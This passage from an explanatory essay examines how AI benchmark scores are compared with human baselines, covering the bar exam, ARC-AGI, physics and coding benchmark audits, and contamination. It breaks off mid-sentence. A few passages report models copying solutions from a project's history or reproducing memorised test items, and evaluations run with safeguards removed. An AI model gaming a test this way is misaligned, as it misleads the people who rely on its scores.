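The 15th percentile for written work is less certain, and probably too low. Martínez treated everyone with a written score under 135 as having failed the exam, though a candidate can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers. He accepts that this assumption is implausible but expects the errors in the two halves to cancel out, which they probably don't. About 42 in 100 first-timers do worse than GPT-4 on the written half, and 31 in 100 fail the exam. Even if all 31 are among the 42, the other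 11 are people who pass, and they make up 16% of the 69 who pass. If only 25 of the 31 are among the 42, the other 17 make up 25% of those who pass. The 15th percentile is therefore about the lowest value that his data allow. The same reasoning applies to the 69th percentile for multiple choice.

There are also doubts about the written score. The graders were lawyers from the original research team, which reported no official marking scheme and no training in grading this exam. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland whose own marks are unknown. The multiple-choice result is much more reliable, since GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right when Martínez repeated that part, against 75.7% in the original. But the result still depended on the instructions. GPT-4 ranked at the 48th percentile of those who passed when it was simply asked to answer the question, and at the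 82nd when it was given worked examples and the best settings.

The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Few readers would take "test takers" to mean a sitting made up mostly of people who had failed before, even if "approaching the 90th percentile" was an accurate reading of a February chart. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez argues that first-timers are the fairest comparison, or those who passed if the claim is about lawyers. Those who passed do seem the better group for that claim, but they have just spent months revising for this exam, and a lawyer ten years into practice might score lower.

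None of this affects the claim that GPT-4 passed, which is criterion-referenced: 298 is above both 270 and the 273 that Arizona requires.

### One panel, several human scores

Once testers have chosen the group, they still have to reduce many people's results to one number. If nine people each have a 60% chance of solving any item, independently of the others, the human score on a 100-item test will vary widely depending on how testers combine their results.

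| Human score | Result |
|---|---|
| Average person | 60% |
| Best of the nine | about 67% |
| Majority vote (at least five of the nine are right) | 73% |
| Items that at least two people solved | 99.6% |

In this example, the best person leads only by luck, and the last figure is close to 100% even though nobody on the panel scores near that. Real items vary in difficulty, and on a hard one a majority vote can also do worse than an individual. If each person has a 30% chance of getting the item right, the majority is right only 10% of the time.

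The human score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of puzzles with coloured grids, depends heavily on whether it describes the average person or a whole panel. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Epoch AI gives the average human score as 60%, but at least two people solved each puzzle in the evaluation sets, so the benchmark's designers can also say that humans solve 100%. A model that scores 80% is therefore well above the average person but well below the panel.

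The 100% partly reflects how the designers chose the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes testing 407 people on a larger pool of candidate puzzles and dropping those that fewer than two people solved. Between two and ten people attempted each remaining puzzle. This is a sensible way to show that a puzzle is solvable, but it doesn't show that most people can solve it. If nine people tried a puzzle that only 30% of people can solve, it would pass about 80% of the time.

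Even the average depends on what the testers count. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted in the whole pool and 66% of those in the final benchmark. The success rate was 75% when counted by puzzle. It isn't clear which of these calculations, if any, produced the 60% figure. The researchers also counted any view of more than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who looked briefly at a hard puzzle and moved on was recorded as failing it.

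The choice of people seems to have mattered less here than in the bar exam. Participants' occupation, programming skill and mathematical background had no clear relationship with how well they did. A panel of only programmers might therefore have set much the same baseline. However, all the participants were willing to come to a test centre, and according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, the main study took place in San Diego.

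The first version of the benchmark had a different kind of baseline. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried its private puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every one. Because these scores come from two particular people, they are closer to "the best person" than to the average. A later study, *H-ARC* (2024), gave the public puzzles to people recruited online, ten for each puzzle. Of these puzzles, 98.8% were solved by at least one person and over 90% by at least three.

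The claim that people can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games also describes a panel as a whole rather than a typical member. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every human attempt at the 25 public games. At least two people finished each game, but only 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) were successful. All ten people who played the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. A model that finished every game would do far better than a typical participant, and one that finished half of them would still do slightly better.

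ARC Prize also scores how many actions a player needs. It first compared models with the second-best player on each level, then switched to the median player because a single lucky run could set the standard for everyone. This median seems to cover only people who finished the level, since the others have no final action count. A model that needs fewer actions than the median is therefore probably beating a somewhat stronger player than the average participant.

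The average human score, or better the median, shows how a model compares with a typical member of the group, and the best person's score shows whether anyone tested is still ahead of the model. If at least two people solved a task, that shows the task is fair, but it is a poor baseline for a single run of a model. The comparable figure for the model would be the share of tasks it solves in at least two out of ten runs.

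Some benchmarks have no human score, and readers may assume that people would get everything right. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, tested that assumption with 117 people on nine benchmarks of social judgement, moral judgement and everyday reasoning, using 30 items from each. On average, participants' answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. On a task that involved judging whether a remark was supportive, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. On benchmarks like these, a model that agreed with the official answers 95% of the time would be less like people than one that agreed 70% of the time. The result doesn't apply to mathematics, because many of the items tested have no objectively right answer.

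### A cross-section of adults, or experts

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a standard reference group for claims about artificial general intelligence. They would compare models with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper-secondary school, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They want the sample to cover the full range of human ability but also to have the knowledge people normally gain through schooling. The schooling requirement excludes many of the world's adults, so a model's percentile in this sample is not its percentile among all adults.

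The proposal divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others. For each faculty, testers would give the model and the people the same unpublished tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and calculate the percentage of people the model outperforms. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles, which suits models whose abilities are uneven.

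Burnell and colleagues describe a model above the median on all ten faculties as matching "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but it doesn't mean the model matches half the people on all ten. If the ten abilities follow bell curves and every pair correlates at 0.5, a model exactly at the median on every faculty would beat only 1 person in 11 on all ten, and the other ten would each beat it on at least one. Under the same assumptions, only 1 person in 11 is above the median on all ten, so the standard is much harder to meet than "better than average" suggests.

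The researchers also consider a model at the 99th percentile on every faculty. They prefer this standard to requiring the model to beat the best person in the sample, because the margin of error on a maximum is hard to estimate. These profiles are hypothetical so far. The researchers say that there are no good tests for much of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that the link between each faculty and performance on real tasks still needs evidence.

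A broad sample of adults is the right group for finding out whether a model lacks an ability that ordinary people have. Adding experts would help little, since a chemist probably counts objects in a picture about as well as other adults do. But the same sample is nearly useless for testing a claim about specialist knowledge. Most adults would have to guess on a four-option test of advanced chemistry, and they would score around 25%. A model that scored 40% could beat almost all of them and still be far below chemists, which is why GPQA Diamond's baseline comes from experts.

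Experts are also the natural comparison for some questions about risk. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) expect expert performance to be the most informative baseline in most cases. One of the main fears is that a model could let a beginner do what now takes a specialist, and comparing the model with the general public wouldn't show whether it knows that much. But deciding who counts as an expert is difficult. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, microbiologists score 71.2% on questions in their own specialism and 58.3% on a neighbouring subject. A model that scored 65% would be above or below the experts depending on whether the testers had given them questions in their own specialism.

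For a decision about a particular job, the best comparison may be with the people who would otherwise do it. A shop deciding whether to have a model answer its customers would learn more from comparing the model with its own staff than with a national sample of adults or a panel of retail consultants.

### What to look for in a human baseline

Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the use of human baselines in AI evaluation in 2025, and McCaslin and colleagues draw on that review throughout the baseline section of their standard. The problems they take from it include model reports that claim a score "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise, samples too small to give a stable estimate, recruitment that skews the sample, and comparisons of people's scores on a shortened or altered test with the model's score on the full one. Wei and colleagues advise, among other things,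 calculating beforehand how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

McCaslin and colleagues turn this into two levels of requirements. At a minimum, a report must give the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also explain how the researchers recruited and motivated them, and give the uncertainty in the human score. The minimum seems too lenient, because a report could meet it without explaining how the researchers recruited the participants, and GPT-4's drop from the 90th percentile to the 68th came entirely from who had taken the exam.

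Companies have not reported these things consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' spring 2025 reports against the whole standard, including its rules on matters other than baselines. Many details appeared in only some of the reports, and a few appeared in none.

ARC Prize's study of ARC-AGI-3 is better documented than most, and it shows what a reader can learn from each item.

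| What to look for | ARC-AGI-3 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Members of the public at a San Francisco test centre, with no control for demographics | The baseline describes these volunteers, not all adults |
| Number | 458 people in total, but usually 10 to 15 for each public game | Results for single games are rough |
| Qualifications | None required; a mix of education, income, jobs and ages | It supports no claim about experts |
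| Pay | About $130 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game solved | People had a reason to try, but also to abandon a slow game |
| Uncertainty | Attempts and successes for each public game, without margins of error | Readers can work out the margins themselves |

Six of the 12 people who tried one game finished it, a success rate of 50% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 78%. This shows that people can solve the game, but not whether most people would.

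The model's score has its own uncertainty, and a comparison has to combine the two. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% range of 51.7% to 72.3%. The model averages 47.3%, with a range of 42.1% to 52.5%. The ranges overlap slightly, which readers often take to mean that there is no real difference. But if the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is

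√(10.3² + 5.2²) ≈ 11.5

percentage points. The gap is 14.7 points, so the experts are ahead by somewhere between about 3 and 26 points. Fifteen people are enough to show that the model is below this panel, but far too few to say by how much.

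## Giving the model and the people comparable conditions

A chemist who scores 62% from memory might score 80% with a library and a free afternoon. A human baseline therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the people tested, and a model's score depends on its test conditions too. The table lists six conditions that testers often set differently for people and models.

| Condition | What people usually get | What models usually get | Who gains |
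|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A limit in minutes or hours | A limit on steps, or none | The model, unless the limit on steps stops it early |
| Tools and web access | Often none | Anything from none to web search and a code interpreter | The side with tools that the other lacks |
| Attempts | One | One, or several | The model, if one success in several is enough |
| Instructions and practice | A briefing, perhaps a tutorial | A written prompt, after training that may include similar tasks | The model if it trained on similar tasks, people if the prompt is poor |
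| Incentives | Pay, sometimes with a bonus | None needed | The model, if people lose interest |
| Effort and cost | Pay for one session | Any effort setting, sometimes at a cost of thousands of dollars | The model, at its best setting |

These conditions affect one another. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that people had one attempt at each of the benchmark's puzzle games. After 20 minutes, staff prompted them to finish, and after 30, staff stopped them. ARC Prize limits models by number of actions instead, stopping a run that uses five times the human baseline on a level. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can plan every move at length, while a person who did so would run out of time.

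The bonus for each solved game also encouraged people to hurry, and the published protocol mentions no reward for using fewer moves. Some participants did replay levels to improve their efficiency. But when a model needs fewer actions than people did, part of its lead may exist because people had more reason to save time than moves. However, ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, which probably raised the human baseline.

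Tools can change what a test measures. For example, Burnell and colleagues note that if a system can search the internet, questions about historical events test its ability to search rather than its memory.

### One attempt or several

Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of solving an item each time it tries, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that four attempts all fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance of at least one success is

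1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

Pass@k is the share of items a model solves in at least one of k attempts, and mean@k is its average accuracy over all k attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each item on each independent attempt, its pass@4 is 76% and its mean@4 is about 30%. People who solve half the items on their only attempt would score well below the model's pass@4 and well above its mean@4.

Extra attempts help less when items differ in difficulty, as real ones do. If a model always solved 30% of the items and never solved the rest, extra attempts would leave its score at 30%. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on every task, four independent attempts would have raised its score to 96%, so there must be many tasks that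 it almost never solves. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so nearly all of its failures were on tasks that it could sometimes solve.

Pass@k is a fair measure of what a user gets when answers are easy to check and a failed attempt does no harm. A programmer with good automatic tests can run a model four times and keep a version that passes. Pass@k is also the right measure for some claims about danger, since an attacker may need only one success. To compare a model's pass@k with people's results, the tester should also give each person k attempts, with the same feedback after each one.

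Mean@k is the fair comparison when nobody can tell the right answer from the wrong ones, as with most legal or medical advice. A client who receives four different opinions can't make use of the correct one without knowing which it is. Mean@k estimates how often a single answer will be right, and averaging several runs makes the estimate depend less on luck. For work that has to succeed every time, even mean@k overstates reliability, because a model that is right 90% of the time on each of four independent attempts gets all four right only 66% of the time.

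### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same 55 semi-private games: 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with what it calls the Provider Adapter harness. Neither figure is simply a share of games won. If a is the number of actions that the model takes on a level, and h is the median number among people who finished that level, the score for the level is

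(h / a)²

with a small bonus for beating the median and zero for a level that the model doesn't finish. Later levels count for more. A model that takes twice as many actions as the median finisher gets 25%.

A score of 62.7% could therefore come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the median, or from playing some levels efficiently and failing others. The second explanation is probably closer to the truth, because ARC Prize observes that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they work out a game's rules.

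The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses two features of OpenAI's software. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, called compaction, condenses a long history so the model can keep using it. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

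| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

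Changing the reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and by about 3 with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scores 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Preserved reasoning alone is unlikely to explain that gap, since a model with no reasoning effort should have little reasoning to preserve. Compaction may account for much of the gain, but ARC Prize's table doesn't separate the effects of the two features.

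Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. People succeeded in 42% of their attempts at the public games, so each solved game cost roughly $35, including the bonus. The harder private games probably cost more. Astra therefore used moves as efficiently as people did, but cost perhaps ten times as much.

OpenAI concluded that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". It put the 99.9% score in its launch announcement and said in a footnote that its harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance and doesn't specifically target the benchmark. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

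ARC Prize agreed with part of this. It wrote that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" by its measure of action efficiency. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. But ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and ARC Prize had said at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

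It may be reasonable to demand that of an AGI, but ARC Prize didn't demand it of people. Participants had no scratch pad and no code interpreter, but they could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. The adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people, though the Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, because it is the same for all of them. The Next Web points out that the widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%.

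Even 62.7% may be above the average participant's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%, because many people didn't finish every level. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and the estimate apparently covers the easier public games, but it is consistent with the success rate of 42%. Astra with the Standard harness scores below the typical person who finishes a level, but quite possibly above the typical person who plays.

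### Models that look weaker than they are

OpenAI made that estimate while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at the games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long, so Sol had to keep working out the game again. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much output. If the average person does score 48%, the two changes closed about 70% of the gap between Sol and people.

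Researchers call this error under-elicitation, meaning that the test conditions keep a model from showing what it can do. Poor instructions can also cause it, as they did when GPT-4 sat the bar exam without worked examples, and so can cutting the model off too early. OpenAI attributes Sol's score of 5.5% on one test of software attacks to a limit of 300 turns, and reports 11.5% when the model ran into fewer limits.

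A harness can go too far and supply the ability that the test is meant to measure. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers hadn't seen. One harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The first result shows that the model could read the grids and send valid moves. It is weaker evidence that the model could have found the strategy itself, because people had put so much of their own thinking into the harness.

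François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-3, rejects harnesses that are custom-made for the test or contain knowledge of its format. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that are available to every customer. He says that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this if testers report the settings and the cost. His rule seems about right for comparisons with people too. A tester can use practice items to improve the instructions and settings, then leave them unchanged for the test itself.

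Refusals can also make a score understate ability. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three tests in biology and medicinal chemistry because the models refused most of the questions. Counting each refusal as a wrong answer would have given them low scores even if they could have answered correctly. On some other tests, OpenAI took Fable's scores from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. It also ran Astra on two tests of software attacks without the safeguards that customers get. Such scores measure what a model can do, but a customer who wants to know whether the product will help with a biology question should count a refusal as a failure.

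### Contamination and how testers detect it

Contamination makes a model look stronger than it is. The most direct check is to write new test items after the model is trained and compare its scores on the old and new items. An early comparison of this kind used the rebuilt ImageNet.

OpenAI published a recent example with Astra. The company's engineers were concerned that models might have been trained on the older software flaws in ExploitBench, so they built a second version from 20 serious flaws in the Chrome browser, all from June to August 2026.

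| Model | ExploitBench | Version with flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |

Both models did far worse on the new flaws, but contamination may explain only part of the drop. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%. The new set may also be harder for other reasons. OpenAI could have separated these causes by asking human specialists to attempt both sets. If the specialists had done equally well on each, that would suggest that most of the drop came from contamination. Even without human results, the comparison shows that Astra is ahead of Sol on new flaws too, and that Astra's 100% on the old flaws is a poor guide to how it does on new ones.

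Altered copies of test items avoid much of this problem, because the tester changes only the names, the numbers or the order of the options. In an invented example, a model scores 90% on the originals and 75% on the copies, while people who haven't seen either score 70% and 68%. The copies are about 2 points harder for people, so about 13 points of the model's drop need another explanation. The model probably remembers the originals, but it may also be more sensitive to wording than people are, which would be a different weakness.

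The third method is to keep the test private. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones. ARC Prize reports no official scores on the public games, because a program that replays human moves gets 100% on all of them. It uses half of the private games, called semi-private, to test models through the developers' own services, which carries a small risk of a leak.

A model can learn a benchmark's format even when the test items are kept secret. ARC Prize believes that leading models have been trained on large numbers of tasks resembling those in its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence includes a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched a number in a grid to the colour green, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code.

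A model may score higher on a test if it has trained on similar ones. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, scored 30.2% on that test, against about 20% for the company's Fable models. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4 and was statistically tied with Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It stated the hidden rules before its first move in a Witness game built on common mechanics, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used, and ARC Prize attributes the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better reasoning.

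Practising on similar tasks before a test is arguably as fair for a model as for a student, but it makes the model's score weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar problems. A student can work through only a few dozen past papers, so she has to understand the subject to answer a question she hasn't seen. A developer can have a model generate tasks, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the results. ARC Prize points out that this can scale to millions of tasks, which leaves little in the real test that is new to the model. This isn't a problem for claims about familiar work. If a firm wants invoices processed, training on a million invoices is good preparation.

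Human reference groups also differ in how much they have practised. Exam candidates have seen past papers, so a percentile compares a candidate with other prepared people. The people who set the baseline for ARC-AGI-3 were seeing its games for the first time. If a model has practised on thousands of similar games, a fair human comparison would be people who have played such games for months.

### Identical conditions or normal ones

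Burnell and colleagues want people and models to be tested under identical conditions, while OpenAI wants testers to use the same settings as its own products. Both have a good case because they have different claims in mind.

Identical conditions suit a claim about ability, such as the claim that a model solves unfamiliar problems as well as people do. If one side has more time or better tools, nobody can tell whether its lead comes from ability. But identical conditions can still put one side at a disadvantage. In ARC-AGI-3, people look at a coloured picture while the model receives the grid as text. Giving people the text too would make the format identical, but the comparison would be absurd. Conditions should be chosen so that neither side fails for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

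If the claim is about jobs, the person and the model should both work under their normal conditions. An employer chooses between a person who has colleagues, software and a deadline, and a product that has web search. Taking away either one's software would make the comparison neater but less useful. The result must also include cost, because an employer has little reason to switch to a model that matches a chemist but costs ten times her wage.

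| Claim | Conditions for people | Conditions for the model |
|---|---|---|
| It reasons about new chemistry problems as well as chemists do | New problems, no search, one attempt, a generous time limit | The same, with its own reasoning preserved; mean@k |
| It can do a chemist's literature reviews | Library, usual software, normal deadline | The product on sale, with search, at the setting customers use; refusals count as failures |
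| It could help someone carry out a software attack | Specialists with their usual tools and several attempts | Safeguards off, best general harness, pass@k |

A test that gives the model web search and the chemist only her memory doesn't fit any of these rows. The model may win easily, but the result can't show that it reasons better than she does, or that it would outperform her if she could use her library.

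## Checking the questions and the scoring

Even under fair conditions, a test can mislead if its answer key is wrong. Suppose a model can answer 90% of questions of some type and specialists can answer 80%, but 30% of the questions in a test have a wrong official answer. If the model never matches one of those wrong answers, it scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. It will then seem much worse than specialists who scored 80% on a sound test. Ambiguous questions and marking programs that reject good answers can also make a model's score too low.

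### Six physics benchmarks

Physicists who used recent models in their work reported that the models were strong, yet the same models did badly on leading physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a team led from Yale University, investigated this mismatch on six benchmarks, using only text questions with a definite final answer. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics contain problems like those in courses, exams and Olympiads. Experts wrote original questions for the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics), CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and CritPt, which covers most areas of current research.

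The reviewers first checked the question and its official answer. If either was flawed, they recorded a benchmark error. If both were sound but the grading program had rejected a correct answer from the model, they recorded a grader error. They recorded a model error only if the question and official answer were sound and the model's answer was wrong.

Some benchmark errors are easy to see. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers three possible times, but gives no distance or speed. An HLE-Physics question about the angles between stars asks for the ratio of two expressions of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither expression can be negative, yet the official answer is −√2. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was right.

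PHYBench supplied a clear grader error. Three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the question asks for the tension in the rope. The official answer is √6 P/18, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom of Sol's answer by √6 gives

P/(3√6) = √6 P/(3 × 6) = √6 P/18

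so the two are the same, about 0.136P. PHYBench's grader scores an answer by how closely its formula resembles the official one, and it gave Sol zero. A physics teacher would have given full marks.

For four of the benchmarks, physics PhD students reviewed the 250 questions on which Sol had failed every attempt in a preliminary run. They attributed 143 of the failures to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and only 12 to the model. Two students read 196 of the questions and agreed on the cause for 71% of them, and a third review settled the rest. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one student blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. The finding that the model was rarely at fault is therefore more reliable than the split between benchmark and grader errors. But the students also saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which could have steered them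 towards the same verdict.

The review of CMT-Benchmark and CritPt was more thorough. Specialists checked every question they took on, including those the model had passed, and repaired faulty ones where they could. They found faults in 30 of the 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and 21 of the 56 CritPt questions they examined. CritPt's official answers are secret, so the specialists worked out their own.

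The table gives Sol's average score per attempt before and after the corrections. The last column multiplies each score by the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Correct answers per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.2 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.7 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
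| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the new grader credited Sol with many answers that the old graders had rejected. On HLE-Physics, the number of credited answers fell slightly, and the score rose because the team removed 86 questions. If those questions are as bad as the reviewers thought, the team was right to remove them. A physicist who answered all 116 remaining questions correctly, and matched none of the defective answer keys for the other 86, would have scored only 57% on the original test, so Sol's 47.3% was much closer to the maximum than it looked.

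However, the reviewers looked only at questions that Sol had failed, so they would have missed any wrong answers that the original grader had accepted. Sol had already earned credit for 104 of the 116 questions that stayed in, so a high score on them partly reflects how they were selected. Nobody knows how Sol would do on repaired versions of the 86 removed questions. If it failed all of them, it would score about 45% on the full set, and if it did as well on them as on the others, it would score 79%. Ansari and colleagues say that Sol's solution was often correct where the key was wrong, which makes the lower figure unlikely. The selection may also have favoured Sol over its rivals. Claude Fable 5 was level with Sol at 47.0% before the audit and 3 points behind afterwards.

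The two CritPt scores differ in more than the repairs. The company Artificial Analysis measured the 32.3%, which is the average of five attempts on 70 questions, while the 87.5% is the average of four attempts on 54. The different numbers of attempts and questions explain little of the rise. Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 examined questions before any repairs, and it would have scored 66% overall even if it had failed the 14 that nobody examined. Most of the gap must therefore come from the answer keys, the grading or the test conditions, including any difference in the tools Sol could use.

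Ansari and colleagues suspect faulty grading, but they can't confirm it because Artificial Analysis doesn't publish verdicts on individual questions. Their own answer keys could also contain errors, since only one specialist reviewed each question. The specialists could use AI tools as long as they verified the results, and an error they missed might be one that Sol also makes. Anthropic obtained its own expert corrections to 31 CritPt questions, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version. This somewhat supports the audit, although Anthropic benefits from a high score.

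The Yale team has less at stake than a model developer. Part of its funding was a gift from Jump Trading, a trading firm to which two of the core contributors belong, but the firm has no obvious interest in models doing well at physics. The audit supports the conclusion that Sol can solve most well-posed problems of these types. It doesn't show that Sol has reached a human level, because nobody gave the corrected questions to physicists under the same conditions.

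### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems, each requiring a repair to open-source Python software. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and solves the problem if its repair passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the flaws they reported.

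The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the repair. For example, one test requires a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working repair fails if its function has another name. In 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

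These flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the problems. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They read 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 invalid and extrapolated. They judged strictly to get an upper bound, but OpenAI's larger panel still found a much higher rate.

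Contamination pushed scores up. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. Each reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. A score of 80% could therefore be too low because of the tests or too high because of memorization, and the audit doesn't show which effect was larger. Passing the tests also doesn't mean that the code is good enough to use, as METR found by asking the people who maintain such software (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026).

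In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. This harder benchmark from Scale AI has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. By July, OpenAI had withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions called for one space but the hidden test required two.

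Unlike the physics students, OpenAI's reviewers also looked for tests that were too easy to pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. About another 25% had other faults, most of which should make a correct solution fail. Yet the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some that looked close to impossible, unless the engineers were too strict. Copying may partly explain this. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in June because some models took the solution from the project's own history.

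Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure grading errors in both directions. It took 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the solutions worked. According to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026), the official tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. If p is the true share of correct solutions, the score would then be

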